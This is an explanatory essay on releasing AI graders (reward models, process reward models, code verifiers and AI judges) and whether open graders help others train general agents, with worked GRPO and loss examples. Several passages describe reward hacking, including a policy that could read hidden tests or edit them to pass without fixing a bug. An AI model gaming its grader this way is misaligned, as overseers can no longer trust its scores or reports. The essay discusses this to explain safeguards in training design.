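# Open reward models, verifiers and AI judges: whether releasing them helps others train general agents

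## How graders train AI systems, and the dispute over releasing them

A grader is any program or model that scores an AI system's output for use in training. It can be a few lines of code or a language model as large as the system it grades. Most graders are one of four kinds. A reward model is a trained model that gives a whole answer one score, usually learned from the preferences of people or other AI systems. A process reward model scores each step of a solution or each action of an agent. A code verifier is a program that runs the output or compares it with a known correct answer. An AI judge is a language model that grades answers in words, often against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria for the task).

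Some developers publish their graders for anyone to download and run. Whether they should has become a question of AI policy, because several proposals would keep narrow AI systems open and general agents closed. A general agent pursues goals over many steps, with tools, across many kinds of task. A grader looks narrow because it only evaluates outputs, but developers use graders to train general agents.

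### Pretraining and the reinforcement-learning loop

A language model begins as a network with random parameters. Developers run a very large body of text through it, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An optimiser then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This process, called pretraining, needs no grader because the text itself supplies the correct next token. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal of grammar, fact and patterns of reasoning but mostly just continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions.

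Reinforcement learning trains the base model on its own answers, so nobody has to supply example solutions. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers. The policy produces several answers to a task, and a grader scores them. An update then changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with new answers from the updated policy.

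*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an unusually clean example of this training loop. The researchers started the loop directly from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipping the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 graded answers, for a total of about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps. The graders were plain rules. One checked the final answer to a maths problem or ran code against tests, and another checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. The two rewards had equal weight. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy with a single attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over many attempts.

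DeepSeek's researchers call the reward "the source of the training signal", which is literally true in this run. The rise alone does not show whether the reward created the ability or brought out one the model already had from pretraining. That is a separate dispute with its own experiments.

Exact rules can grade arithmetic and code with tests. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* points out that many other goals are easy for a person to judge but hard to write down as an exact function, which is why people built learned reward models. Training on rules alone had left DeepSeek's model weak at writing and open-ended questions, so for the finished R1 the company added a reward model for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, and another for safety, trained on 106,000 labelled prompts. One training stage then used rule-based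 rewards, learned rewards and a reward for keeping to one language.

### What a score does to the policy

A raw score says little on its own. If every answer to an easy question scores 1, another 1 is no news. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced the method that DeepSeek later used for R1, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The standard method before it, PPO, trained a second network to estimate how well the policy could expect to do. GRPO drops that network and compares the answers to a question with one another. For a group of $G$ answers with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

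$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy attempts a problem 8 times and succeeds twice, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Each success therefore gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. (This divides by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does in its definition. Dividing by one less than the group size, the other common convention, gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

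The training objective multiplies each answer's advantage by the ratio of the answer's probability under the new parameters to its probability under the old ones. Raising this objective makes the two successes more probable and the six failures less probable. To keep the steps small, clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio far from 1 in a single update, and a penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of itself.

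With one success in 8 instead of two, that success would get +2.65, so rarer successes have a stronger effect on training. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and so is the standard deviation. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) describes, so the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. The same happens if all eight succeed, or if a reward model gives all eight a 0.7. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these "silent groups" and notes that the question may still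 be a good one, even though this sample of answers had no contrast. One remedy is to score each answer against a fixed constant instead of the group's mean, so that a unanimous group still changes the policy. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, instead discards the silent groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed results. Its developers did this because the number of questions that the policy always got right kept rising during training, which left less and less of each batch for the policy to learn from.

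How useful a grader is for training depends on the policy it grades. The grader has to distinguish better from worse answers among those the policy produces, and the policy has to succeed some of the time. A fixed set of tasks also becomes less useful as the policy improves, so further training requires harder tasks and graders that can still mark them.

### The proposal to open tools and close agents

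In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, distinguishes narrow from general AI systems by rating them on autonomy, generality and capability. He wants a "Gate" to stay closed to any system that is high in all three. He calls the rest Tool AI and wants companies to keep building it. His examples include an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which is capable but narrow. He considers systems with two of the properties riskier and in need of more care. Because anyone can strip out a model's safeguards once its weights are public, Aguirre also wants strong restrictions on what developers may release, and he does not say outright that the weights of narrow systems should be open. The case for opening them comes from writers on tiered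 openness, who would match the conditions of release to the risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would let rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety decide how openly a developer releases a model. CFG's *can open weight models ever be safe* would put stricter conditions on more advanced systems and might, in future, reserve some weights for verified users. Combining Aguirre's distinction with tiered openness gives a seemingly simple rule, which is to publish the weights of narrow tools and keep those of general agents closed.

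Aguirre's test is awkward to apply to graders because it assesses a system's own properties, whereas the worry about graders is what other people can build with them. A program that checks maths answers passes easily, since it has no autonomy or generality. An AI judge is usually a general language model, though it is passive while grading.

### The case that graders are harmless

People concerned about safety made the early case for releasing reward models. *On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models* appeared on the forum LessWrong under the name elandgre. The forum's index of posts on RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) dates it to 2 January 2023, about a month after ChatGPT came out. Its author distinguishes capability, which comes from scaling models up, from alignment, which comes from tuning a model to use its capabilities in ways people prefer, and places reward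 models on the alignment side. The author argues that releasing them would reduce the extra cost of building an aligned system, let outsiders look for where reward functions fail, and let the public inspect the values that systems learn.

The author is unsure whether anyone should publish the largest language models, but calls reward models "much safer to open source". The only reason the post gives is that most of a language model's capability comes from pretraining and the final stage of tuning adds little. Others at the time wanted access to reward models for the sake of transparency. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, complained that developers credited reward models with much of their systems' performance while very few descriptions of the models' capabilities, evaluations or training methods existed. Interconnects'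 *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* called for researchers to get access to the one part of the process they had never been able to probe.

A fuller version of the harmlessness argument needs more than the post's single premise. It can run like this:

1. (H1) A grader only scores. It takes in an answer and returns a number or a verdict.
2. (H2) What is narrow in function is narrow in what it enables.
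3. (H3) A trained system's ability comes from pretraining, and a grader's scores only bring it out.
4. (H4) Anyone who wants a grader and cannot download one has substitutes.

Therefore the release of a grader adds little to anyone's power to train general agents.

H1 is close to true by definition, at least for a code verifier, so it proves very little without H2. A grader that cannot perform a task itself may still help train a system that can. H3 and H4 are each meant to be sufficient on their own. If pretraining supplies all the ability that matters, controlling graders does not control that ability. If substitutes are cheap and good, withholding a grader delays its would-be user only briefly.

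Advocates of release seldom mention that H4 limits the benefits of publishing a grader as well as the harms. To the extent that substitutes are good, publishing one does little harm but also little good. The LessWrong post claims large benefits. It says that with an open reward model the cost of developing one "drops to 0", and that tuning from human feedback makes models so much more useful that its author speaks of a performance subsidy. Anyone who downloads the grader gets those savings, whatever they intend to train. The author also expects that pushing models to the edge of human ability will take reward signals from experts, in new mathematics for example, and that an open project could collect these better than any single company. For a reader worried about helping others train general agents, that passage supplies most of an argument against release.

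### The case that graders leak

The opposing argument, here called the leak argument, is a reconstruction from claims that different people have made for other purposes:

1. (L1) Training a general agent requires a reward signal.
2. (L2) Open graders together supply that signal across many kinds of task.
3. (L3) The signal is not available as cheaply in any other way.

Therefore open graders hand others a substantial part of what they need to train general agents, even if each grader is narrow.

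DeepSeek's account of its own training gives some support to L1 and a small-scale example of L2, since the company widened its model's range partly by adding graders. For L3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), says it is really difficult to get real rewards, equivalent to winning a game, for open-ended problems. If that is still true, good graders for such problems are scarce and releasing one matters.

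However, the same remark counts against L2. Karpathy calls the reward model that developers train for language models "just a vibe check", a stand-in for what looks good to human raters, and warns that the model being trained soon learns to game it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. DeepSeek ran into it and used its preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second reinforcement-learning stage. A published grader that stops working after a few hundred steps gives other developers less help than its label suggests.

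Some of the premises contradict each other and some only seem to. H4 and L3 can't both be right about the same grader, but their disagreement is largely about prices, so evidence can settle it case by case. H3 and L1 are compatible. Pretraining could supply every skill an agent uses, and the agent could still need rewards to use those skills reliably over a long task. Graders would then matter even though they created no skills. H2 concerns one grader and L2 concerns all of them together. This is a problem for any rule that reviews releases one at a time, because every grader could pass review and the collection could still be enough to train a general agent. Aguirre describes building safe systems from modules, none of them close to general intelligence, so that "only the composite system as a whole" would be both highly general and highly capable. He finds this reassuring because people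 could monitor how the parts work together, but when anyone can download graders, nobody is in a position to monitor how they are combined.

Even if the leak argument is right, a trainer needs much more than an open grader. DeepSeek started with a strong base model, and it also needed tasks, software to run them and the computing power to generate millions of long answers. Open graders make one input easier to obtain, and how much that helps depends on which of the others the trainer already has.

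## Reward models, process reward models, code verifiers and AI judges

How much work an open grader saves a trainer depends on whether most of the effort goes into building it or running it. Most of the effort in making a reward model goes into collecting and cleaning data, and anyone who downloads the weights benefits from that work without repeating it. An AI judge can be an ordinary language model with a good prompt, which takes little effort to set up but requires another call to a large model for every score.

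### Reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and a finished answer and outputs one number. Developers usually build it from an existing language model, which converts the text it has processed into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The language model's last layer, the language head, turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Developers replace this layer with one that combines the same numbers into a single score. They normally take the score at the last token of the answer, when the network has processed the whole text. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden state has 4,096 entries, so the new layer needs about 4,096 weights. The other roughly 7.5 billion parameters come from the general model, and training then adjusts them.

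The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person or another model preferred. To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r_c$ is the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ the score of the rejected one, the predicted probability of the choice is

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c} + e^{r_r}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

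and the Bradley-Terry loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(\text{chosen beats rejected})$$

Suppose the model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5 and $e^{-1.5}$ is about 0.22, so the model's probability that the person prefers the chosen answer is 1/1.22, or 0.82. The loss is −ln 0.82, or 0.20. If the person had preferred the other answer, the probability of that choice would have been 0.18 and the loss 1.70. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score has a magnitude of one minus the probability, so it is 0.18 when the model ranks the answers as the person did and 0.82 when it ranks them the other way. The pairs that the model gets wrong therefore have the most influence on training.

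The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing on its own, and a rule such as "accept every answer above 1" has no basis until someone calibrates it. This is not a problem for GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean removes any constant that the reward model adds to all answers to a question.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a variant trained on correctness, the outcome reward model, which predicts at every token whether the final answer will be right. Its labels depend only on the final answer, so if a solution reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, all its tokens are labeled correct. The textbook describes this design as relatively niche and notes that some papers use the name more loosely for any model that predicts whether an answer is correct.

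*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes eight open reward models that the Chinese company Skywork AI released. They have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and start from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. All eight use the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and most of the paper is about the data. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Over 99% of the 40 million contain text that language models wrote.

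Curation had two stages. The first took eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. People checked some of the pairs using search engines, code execution and chat assistants, but had to make the final judgement themselves. The team trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs, tested it against the human-checked ones, and searched the pool for pairs resembling those it got wrong. Several language models then labelled these new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. In the second stage, which involved no people, the team compared the labels of the remaining tens of millions of pairs with the best reward model so far and had language models judge the pairs where they disagreed. It also filtered the pairs with another reward model, trained only on human-checked data.

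In a test of one round, adding pairs filtered by humans raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while adding pairs filtered only by language models raised it by 0.1. Quantity mattered less than filtering. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs gave no improvement over the small starting set, but about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outscore the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. Careful human checking is therefore the scarce ingredient in these models, and anyone who downloads the weights benefits from it. The result also means that a rival could get close with far fewer than 26 million pairs. These scores come from benchmarks for reward models, and Liu and colleagues point out that results on the best-known one, RewardBench, are a weak guide to how well a reward model works in training.

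A reward model scores an answer much faster than a policy of the same size can write it, because it processes all the tokens together while the policy produces them one after another. Both need about the same amount of arithmetic. By the usual rule of thumb, a network performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so an 8-billion-parameter reward model needs roughly 16 trillion operations to score an answer of 1,000 tokens. The 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model needs about a thirteenth of that, but it averages 70.9 on the benchmarks, against 85.8 for the largest model trained on the same pairs. Length is a tighter limit than compute. Liu and colleagues trained on texts of at most 16,000 tokens, and the full record of an agent's work on a long task can easily exceed that.

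### Process reward models

A process reward model takes in the problem and the steps so far and gives each step a score. The underlying network is much the same as in a reward model. Developers mark the end of each step with a separator, such as a blank line, and attach the label there. Training ignores the model's output at every other token. If $p_i$ is the model's probability that step $i$ is correct and $y_i$ is its label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, the loss for a solution with $K$ steps is

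$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[ y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \right]$$

A probability of 0.9 on a correct step adds 0.11 to the loss, and the same probability on an incorrect step adds 2.30.

The hard part is getting the labels, because labelling each step is slow and the annotators need to understand the mathematics. OpenAI's PRM800K dataset, released in 2023 with the paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*, contains about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. Annotators marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral. Lambert's textbook notes that labels of this kind describe the step itself and do not necessarily show whether the solution is on a promising path. A true statement that does not help solve the problem still counts as correct.

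Math-Shepherd, a method from later the same year, replaced the annotators with sampling. To label a step, a program has a language model finish the solution several times from that step and calculates the fraction of completions that reach the known answer. Suppose a shop receives 12 boxes of 8 pens, 15 of the pens are faulty, and the problem is to find how many are good. The first step is "12 × 8 = 96". If six of eight completions from this step reach the correct answer, 81, the step's label is 6/8 = 0.75. A cruder version labels a step 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 if none does, so this step's label would be 1.

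Now suppose the next step is "96 − 15 = 71", which is wrong, and one of the eight continuations corrects the error and reaches the right answer. The fractional label is 1/8 = 0.125, which is appropriately low, but the any-success label is 1, the same as for the correct step. Even the fractional label is rough, because with eight draws and a true success rate of 0.75 the standard error is about 0.15, and halving it would take 32 draws. More draws would not fix a second problem, which is that the label measures how likely this particular language model is to finish successfully from that step. A correct step in a hard problem may therefore get a low label because the model cannot do the rest.

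Later work found that these faults matter. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reported that process reward models trained on labels from sampling generally did worse, and carried over less well to new problems, than those trained on labels from people or an AI judge. The team got better results by keeping only the examples on which sampling and an AI judge agreed. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step means generating 80 partial solutions.

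*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) scores each of an agent's actions by its promise and progress, because correctness is the wrong thing to measure for agents. An agent that clicks the wrong link on a website can press the back button and carry on. An agent that wants to post a comment may have to leave the page for a login form, which looks like a detour but is necessary. Promise is the probability of eventual success after the action, and progress is the change in that probability since the previous action. If opening the login form raises the estimated chance of success from 0.40 to 0.55, the action has a promise of 0.55 and a progress of +0.15.

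The model predicts promise, and progress is the change from one prediction to the next. The loss has separate terms for errors in the predictions and errors in these changes, so training also corrects a model whose predictions are about right on average but change in the wrong places.

Xi and colleagues avoid sampling continuations from every action by using temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. The agent attempts the task once, and every action in that attempt gets a label that combines the final outcome with the partly trained model's predictions at later actions. A parameter sets the mixture. At one extreme the label is 1 or 0 for whether the attempt succeeded, which is noisy, and at the other it is the model's own current prediction, which may be biased. Values in between trade noise against bias.

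The tests used a simulated online shop, a small grid world with written instructions and a text-based crafting game. At each turn the system proposed eight actions from each of eight partial attempts, scored all 64 and kept the best eight. In the shop, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 76.0 when AgentPRM scored the actions and 57.0 when an outcome reward model did. The same model scored 46.0 without search, after ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations. AgentPRM also led by 56.7 to 43.3 in the crafting game and by a narrower 89.8 to 83.7 in the grid world. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model in the shop, widening the search lowered the score from 19.5 to 8.0 with the outcome reward model but raised it from 30.5 to 62.5 with AgentPRM. A wider search examines more candidates, so it also finds more that the reward model overrates.

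These are simple environments and very small policies, so the results don't establish that step scores help as much in real software or on the open web. Promise is defined as the chance that a particular policy will succeed, so a process reward model trained on a weak agent's attempts will underrate actions from which a stronger agent could easily finish the task. Anyone who downloads the model for a stronger agent may need to retrain it on that agent's own attempts.

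The way a trainer turns step scores into a reward also affects what the policy learns. If the reward is the sum of the scores and each step gets 0.9, a five-step solution earns 4.5 and a ten-step solution earns 9.0, so the policy learns to pad its solutions. If the reward is the sum of the changes, as with progress, the intermediate values cancel and the total is the last value minus the first, however many steps there are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends process reward models partly because of a theorem that such shaped rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The theorem covers rewards built from changes, not a plain sum of step scores. The guide also lists process reward models as harder to hack than outcome reward models, but DeepSeek's researchers tried them for R1 and gave them up, citing reward hacking as one reason.

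Developers release process reward models as weights, and sometimes release the step labels too, as OpenAI did with PRM800K. The Qwen team published models for mathematics with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The compute needed to run a process reward model depends on how it is used, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* rates it as high because these models score every step. Scoring all the steps of a finished solution takes one pass, which uses about as much compute as an ordinary reward model. A search needs scores while the solution is still being written. With 64 candidates at each turn, as in the widest AgentPRM search, a ten-action task needs 640 scores.

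### Code verifiers

A code verifier takes in a program, or an answer in a fixed format, and returns a verdict, usually 1 or 0. It contains no trained model. To see what goes into making one, suppose an open-source date library once read the duration "1h30m" as 60 minutes instead of 90, until a developer fixed the bug and added tests for it.

To turn that fix into a training task, someone takes a snapshot of the repository from just before it. They install the snapshot in a container, a sealed package with its own operating-system files, language version and libraries, so that the code behaves the same way on any machine. Then they run the project's tests, including the new ones, on the code before and after the fix. Suppose 3 tests fail before the fix and pass after it, and another 210 pass both times. The grader needs the 3 tests to check whether the bug is gone and the 210 to check whether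 the repair has broken anything else. Tests that pass on some runs and fail on others must be removed, since they would make the reward random.

During training, the policy gets the bug report and a copy of the container without the new tests. It can search and edit the files, run commands and write its own tests. When it stops, a script applies its changes to a clean copy of the snapshot, puts the official test files in place and runs all 213 tests under a time limit. The reward is 1 if every test passes in time and 0 otherwise.

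The precautions all keep the policy from passing the tests without fixing the bug. If the policy could read the 3 new tests, it might write code that returns 90 for exactly the input in the test. If the script ran the tests in the policy's own working copy, the policy might have edited them. The reward is all-or-nothing because rewarding the fraction of tests passed would give an untouched repository 210/213, or 0.986, and leave almost nothing to gain by fixing the bug. However, a nearly complete repair then gets the same reward as no repair, which makes silent groups more likely on hard tasks.

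A script that checks mathematical answers is far simpler. It finds the final answer in an agreed place, such as a marked box at the end, and compares it with the stored solution. Most of the code handles notation, because 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 should all count as the same number. For algebraic expressions, the script may call a symbolic algebra program to test whether they are equal. The script doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same score as an answer backed by a proof. The same script works for any problem with a known answer of the right form, whereas the 213 tests for the date library can only grade work on one bug in one project.

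When developers release an answer checker, nearly all the value is in the problems and their answers, because the checker itself may be a few dozen lines that any programmer could rewrite in an afternoon. For software tasks, the tests are useless without the snapshot and the container, so developers publish all three together. This makes the release an RL environment (tasks, the software in which the policy attempts them, and a grader) rather than a grader alone. Public collections of these environments now exist. Each task has to be prepared, but much of the work can be automated because the project's developers have already written the fix and the tests.

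Checking a mathematical answer usually takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary processor, but running a test suite can take minutes. If the date library's tests need two minutes and a training step uses 512 attempts, as DeepSeek's did, grading one step takes about 17 hours of computing, or 16 minutes when spread over 64 containers. The expensive graphics processors may sit idle during that time unless the trainer gives them other work.

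### AI judges

An AI judge can grade work that tests and stored answers cannot, such as a medical explanation or a literature review. Developers commonly have the judge either mark a single answer against a rubric or compare it with another answer, and a program then converts the verdict to a number.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Anisha Gunjal and colleagues, made rubric marks the reward for GRPO and, according to Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, improved on judges that only gave an overall rating on a scale. Each prompt has its own rubric. For the question of which disease a long-term lack of vitamin B1 causes, one public dataset has 23 criteria with weights from 3 to 10, and among the heaviest is that the answer names beriberi. The judge gets the question, the answer and the numbered criteria, and returns "true" or "false" for each with a sentence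 of explanation. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $v_i$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With three criteria weighted 10, 7 and 3, an answer that meets the first and the last scores 13/20 = 0.65.

Most later work has focused on the rubrics. Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) derive a checklist from each instruction and use ordinary programs to check the items that code can verify, so their grader combines an AI judge with a code verifier. Other groups generate rubrics automatically in large numbers, or add criteria during training by comparing the policy's own answers. *POW3R* (2026) keeps the criteria but adjusts their weights during training, favoring those that separate better answers from worse ones. This suits GRPO, which compares answers within a group, because a criterion that every answer satisfies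 doesn't help distinguish them.

Training with an AI judge takes many calls. Rezaei and colleagues trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, with 16 answers to each prompt and five passes through the data, so each prompt needed 80 calls to the judge. That comes to about 1.0 million calls for the 12,519 medical prompts and about 1.6 million for the 19,806 science prompts. Each update used 128 prompts, or 2,048 calls. These figures assume that one call scores an answer against the whole rubric. If each criterion needed a separate call and every rubric had 23 criteria, the medical set would take about 23 million calls. Slow, rate-limited or failed calls also delay training, because each update has to wait for its scores.

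The default judge in these runs was GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model. When the researchers replaced it with gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, the 7-billion-parameter policy's best score on the science questions rose from 36.3 to 39.2. The gain on the medical questions was smaller. A better judge can therefore produce a better policy, but each call costs more. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as a general-purpose model, and the researchers made it a grader just by giving it a grading prompt. Rezaei and colleagues wanted to remove the judge from training, so they had an interest in showing its cost, but anyone can work out the number of calls from the settings.

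Judges that compare two answers are often trained specifically for that task. Researchers call a language model trained to express preferences in text a generative reward model. It keeps its language head, whereas a scalar reward model outputs a single number. The prompt contains the question and both answers, labelled A and B, and training raises the probability of the letter that matches the human choice. Newer versions write out their reasoning about each answer before giving the letter. *Introduction to Skywork Critic Series Models* presents SkyworkAI's openly downloadable pairwise judges, which are built on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 3.1.

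A more accurate judge does not necessarily give a better training signal. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preference data, from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative one was much better at picking the preferred answer of a pair, but most of this advantage disappeared when they used the two models for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer. To get one from a pairwise judge, researchers usually have it compare each answer with a reference answer and use the probability of the letter A, which stands for the answer being scored, as the reward. Once the judge has written out its reasoning, this probability tends to be close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning has already settled the verdict. An answer slightly better than the reference then gets almost the same reward as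 one that is far better.

To fix this, they hold a tournament among the answers and reward each by its number of wins. With four answers and a clear order, the wins are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended chat, the policy scored 41.3% with these rewards, compared with 35.8% with probability-based rewards. Sometimes the verdicts form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so the method asks the judge several times and drops the least-supported verdicts until the circle breaks. Win counts only loosely reflect how much better one answer is than another, although the researchers argue that they capture this. Four nearly equal answers get the same 3, 2, 1 and 0 as four very unequal ones, so the policy may be learning from noise when the answers are nearly equal.

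Tournaments also take a lot of compute. Comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 calls to the judge, and a sorting procedure takes roughly 64. Wang and colleagues reduce this further by comparing each answer with a few fixed anchor answers, which takes 32 calls with two anchors. Asking the judge about each pair several times multiplies these counts, and a judge that writes out its reasoning generates hundreds of tokens, while a scalar reward model generates none.

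Some questions are beyond a judge's own knowledge, however long it reasons. *OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenRM, a judge that can search Wikipedia and research papers. Given a question and two long answers, it chooses a search tool, reads the result, decides whether to search again, and then names the better answer with a short explanation. The researchers trained OpenRM with GRPO, starting from a Qwen chat model with 7 billion parameters. They rewarded it for a correct verdict, and added a bonus for suitable tool use only when the verdict was correct. They therefore used a simple verifier, which compared the verdict with a stored label, to train a more flexible judge.

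Hu and colleagues made more than 27,000 training pairs for OpenRM without human labelling. A language model wrote a question about a document and answered it twice, once with the document and once without. They labelled the answer written with the document as better. They report that OpenRM beat existing reward models on five test sets, and that a policy trained on examples it selected did better than one trained on examples selected by other graders. Three of the five test sets were made the same way as the training pairs, so a judge can do well on them by learning to recognise which answer was written with the document. Having a source is often a fair sign of quality in factual writing, but a model that already knows the subject may answer just as well without one.

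OpenRM also does more than return a score. It plans several steps, uses tools and acts on what it finds, and the skills it learns resemble those of a small research agent. A released AI judge may consist of trained weights, as with the Skywork judges, or only of prompts and rubrics that people can use with any capable language model.

### The four kinds compared

The costs in the table are for grading during training and leave out the cost of making the grader.

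| Kind of grader | What goes in | What comes out | How developers make it | What a release contains | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A prompt and a finished answer | One number, meaningful only beside other answers to the same prompt | Replace a language model's head and train on preference pairs | Weights, sometimes the pairs | Low: one pass through the text |
| Process reward model | A problem or task and the steps so far | A score for each step or action | Train on step labels from people, sampled continuations or an agent's attempts | Weights, sometimes the step labels | Low for a finished solution, high when it guides a search |
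| Code verifier | A program or a final answer | Usually 1 or 0 | Write tests or a comparison script and prepare each task | Script and answers, or snapshot, container and tests | From a fraction of a second to minutes on ordinary processors |
| AI judge | A question and one or more answers, often with a rubric | Verdicts in words, which a program turns into a number | Prompt a general language model, or train one to judge | Weights, or only prompts and rubrics | High: at least one model call per answer, more with comparisons or tools |

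## What "narrow" means when it is said of a grader

Calling a grader narrow can mean four things. A grader is narrow in output if it returns only a score or a verdict, narrow in weights if the released files contain no general model, narrow in subject if it can grade only one kind of work, and narrow in use if it can help people build only limited systems. Most graders are narrow in output, but anyone who wants to keep general agents closed is concerned with whether a grader is narrow in use.

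The harmlessness argument moves from what a grader outputs to what it can be used for. Its premise is that a tool with a narrow function enables only narrow things, which sounds safe mainly because it uses "narrow" twice. Without that word, the claim is that a program that returns only numbers can't do much to help train a system that does far more. That claim needs its own argument, and the four graders below are a way to test it.

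| Grader | Output | Weights | Subject | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-checking script | 1 or 0 | None | Problems with a known answer in a form the script can read | Training any model that attempts such problems |
| Scalar reward model made from an 8-billion-parameter chat model | One number | Most of a general chat model | Almost any request to a chat assistant | Training or steering chat models |
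| Generative reward model | Verdicts in words, though it can write other text | A complete general language model | Almost anything it can read | Grading, plus whatever else the language model can do |
| Toxicity predictor for molecules | A predicted toxicity | No general model | Molecules | Designing safer drugs, or more toxic molecules |

### What the weights contain

Unlike an answer-checking script, a scalar reward model has billions of weights that could leak. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Skywork lists one of its earlier reward models under "text-classification" and says it started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's general chat model. The label describes the reward model's output, but almost everything inside it comes from the chat model.

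A reward model can't write without the chat model's output layer. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the insides of reward models, had to rebuild tools made for language models because those tools need an output for every token in the vocabulary. But when the base model is public, anyone can download the missing layer and put it back. The result may write worse than the original, because preference training has changed the layers beneath. Some reward models still contain the layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that many language models use one table of numbers both to read tokens in and to predict the next one, and a reward model made from such a model still needs the table for reading. Llama 3.1 8B uses two separate tables, so reward models made from it lose about half a billion weights.

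There is good evidence that pretraining still influences a model after it is converted into a reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word reply to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Of two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, the one made from Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one made from Llama to "Freedom". The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the underlying Gemma and Llama models assign to words, and in reward models they trained themselves. These findings concern values and don't measure how much of the chat model's ability remains, but they show that a reward model's scores reflect a good deal that it didn't learn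 from its preference data.

*DogeRM* (2024) is more direct evidence about ability. It merges the parameters of a reward model with those of a language model fine-tuned from the same base, to give the reward model knowledge of a particular field. This kind of merging can work only if the corresponding parameters of the two networks are still close to each other.

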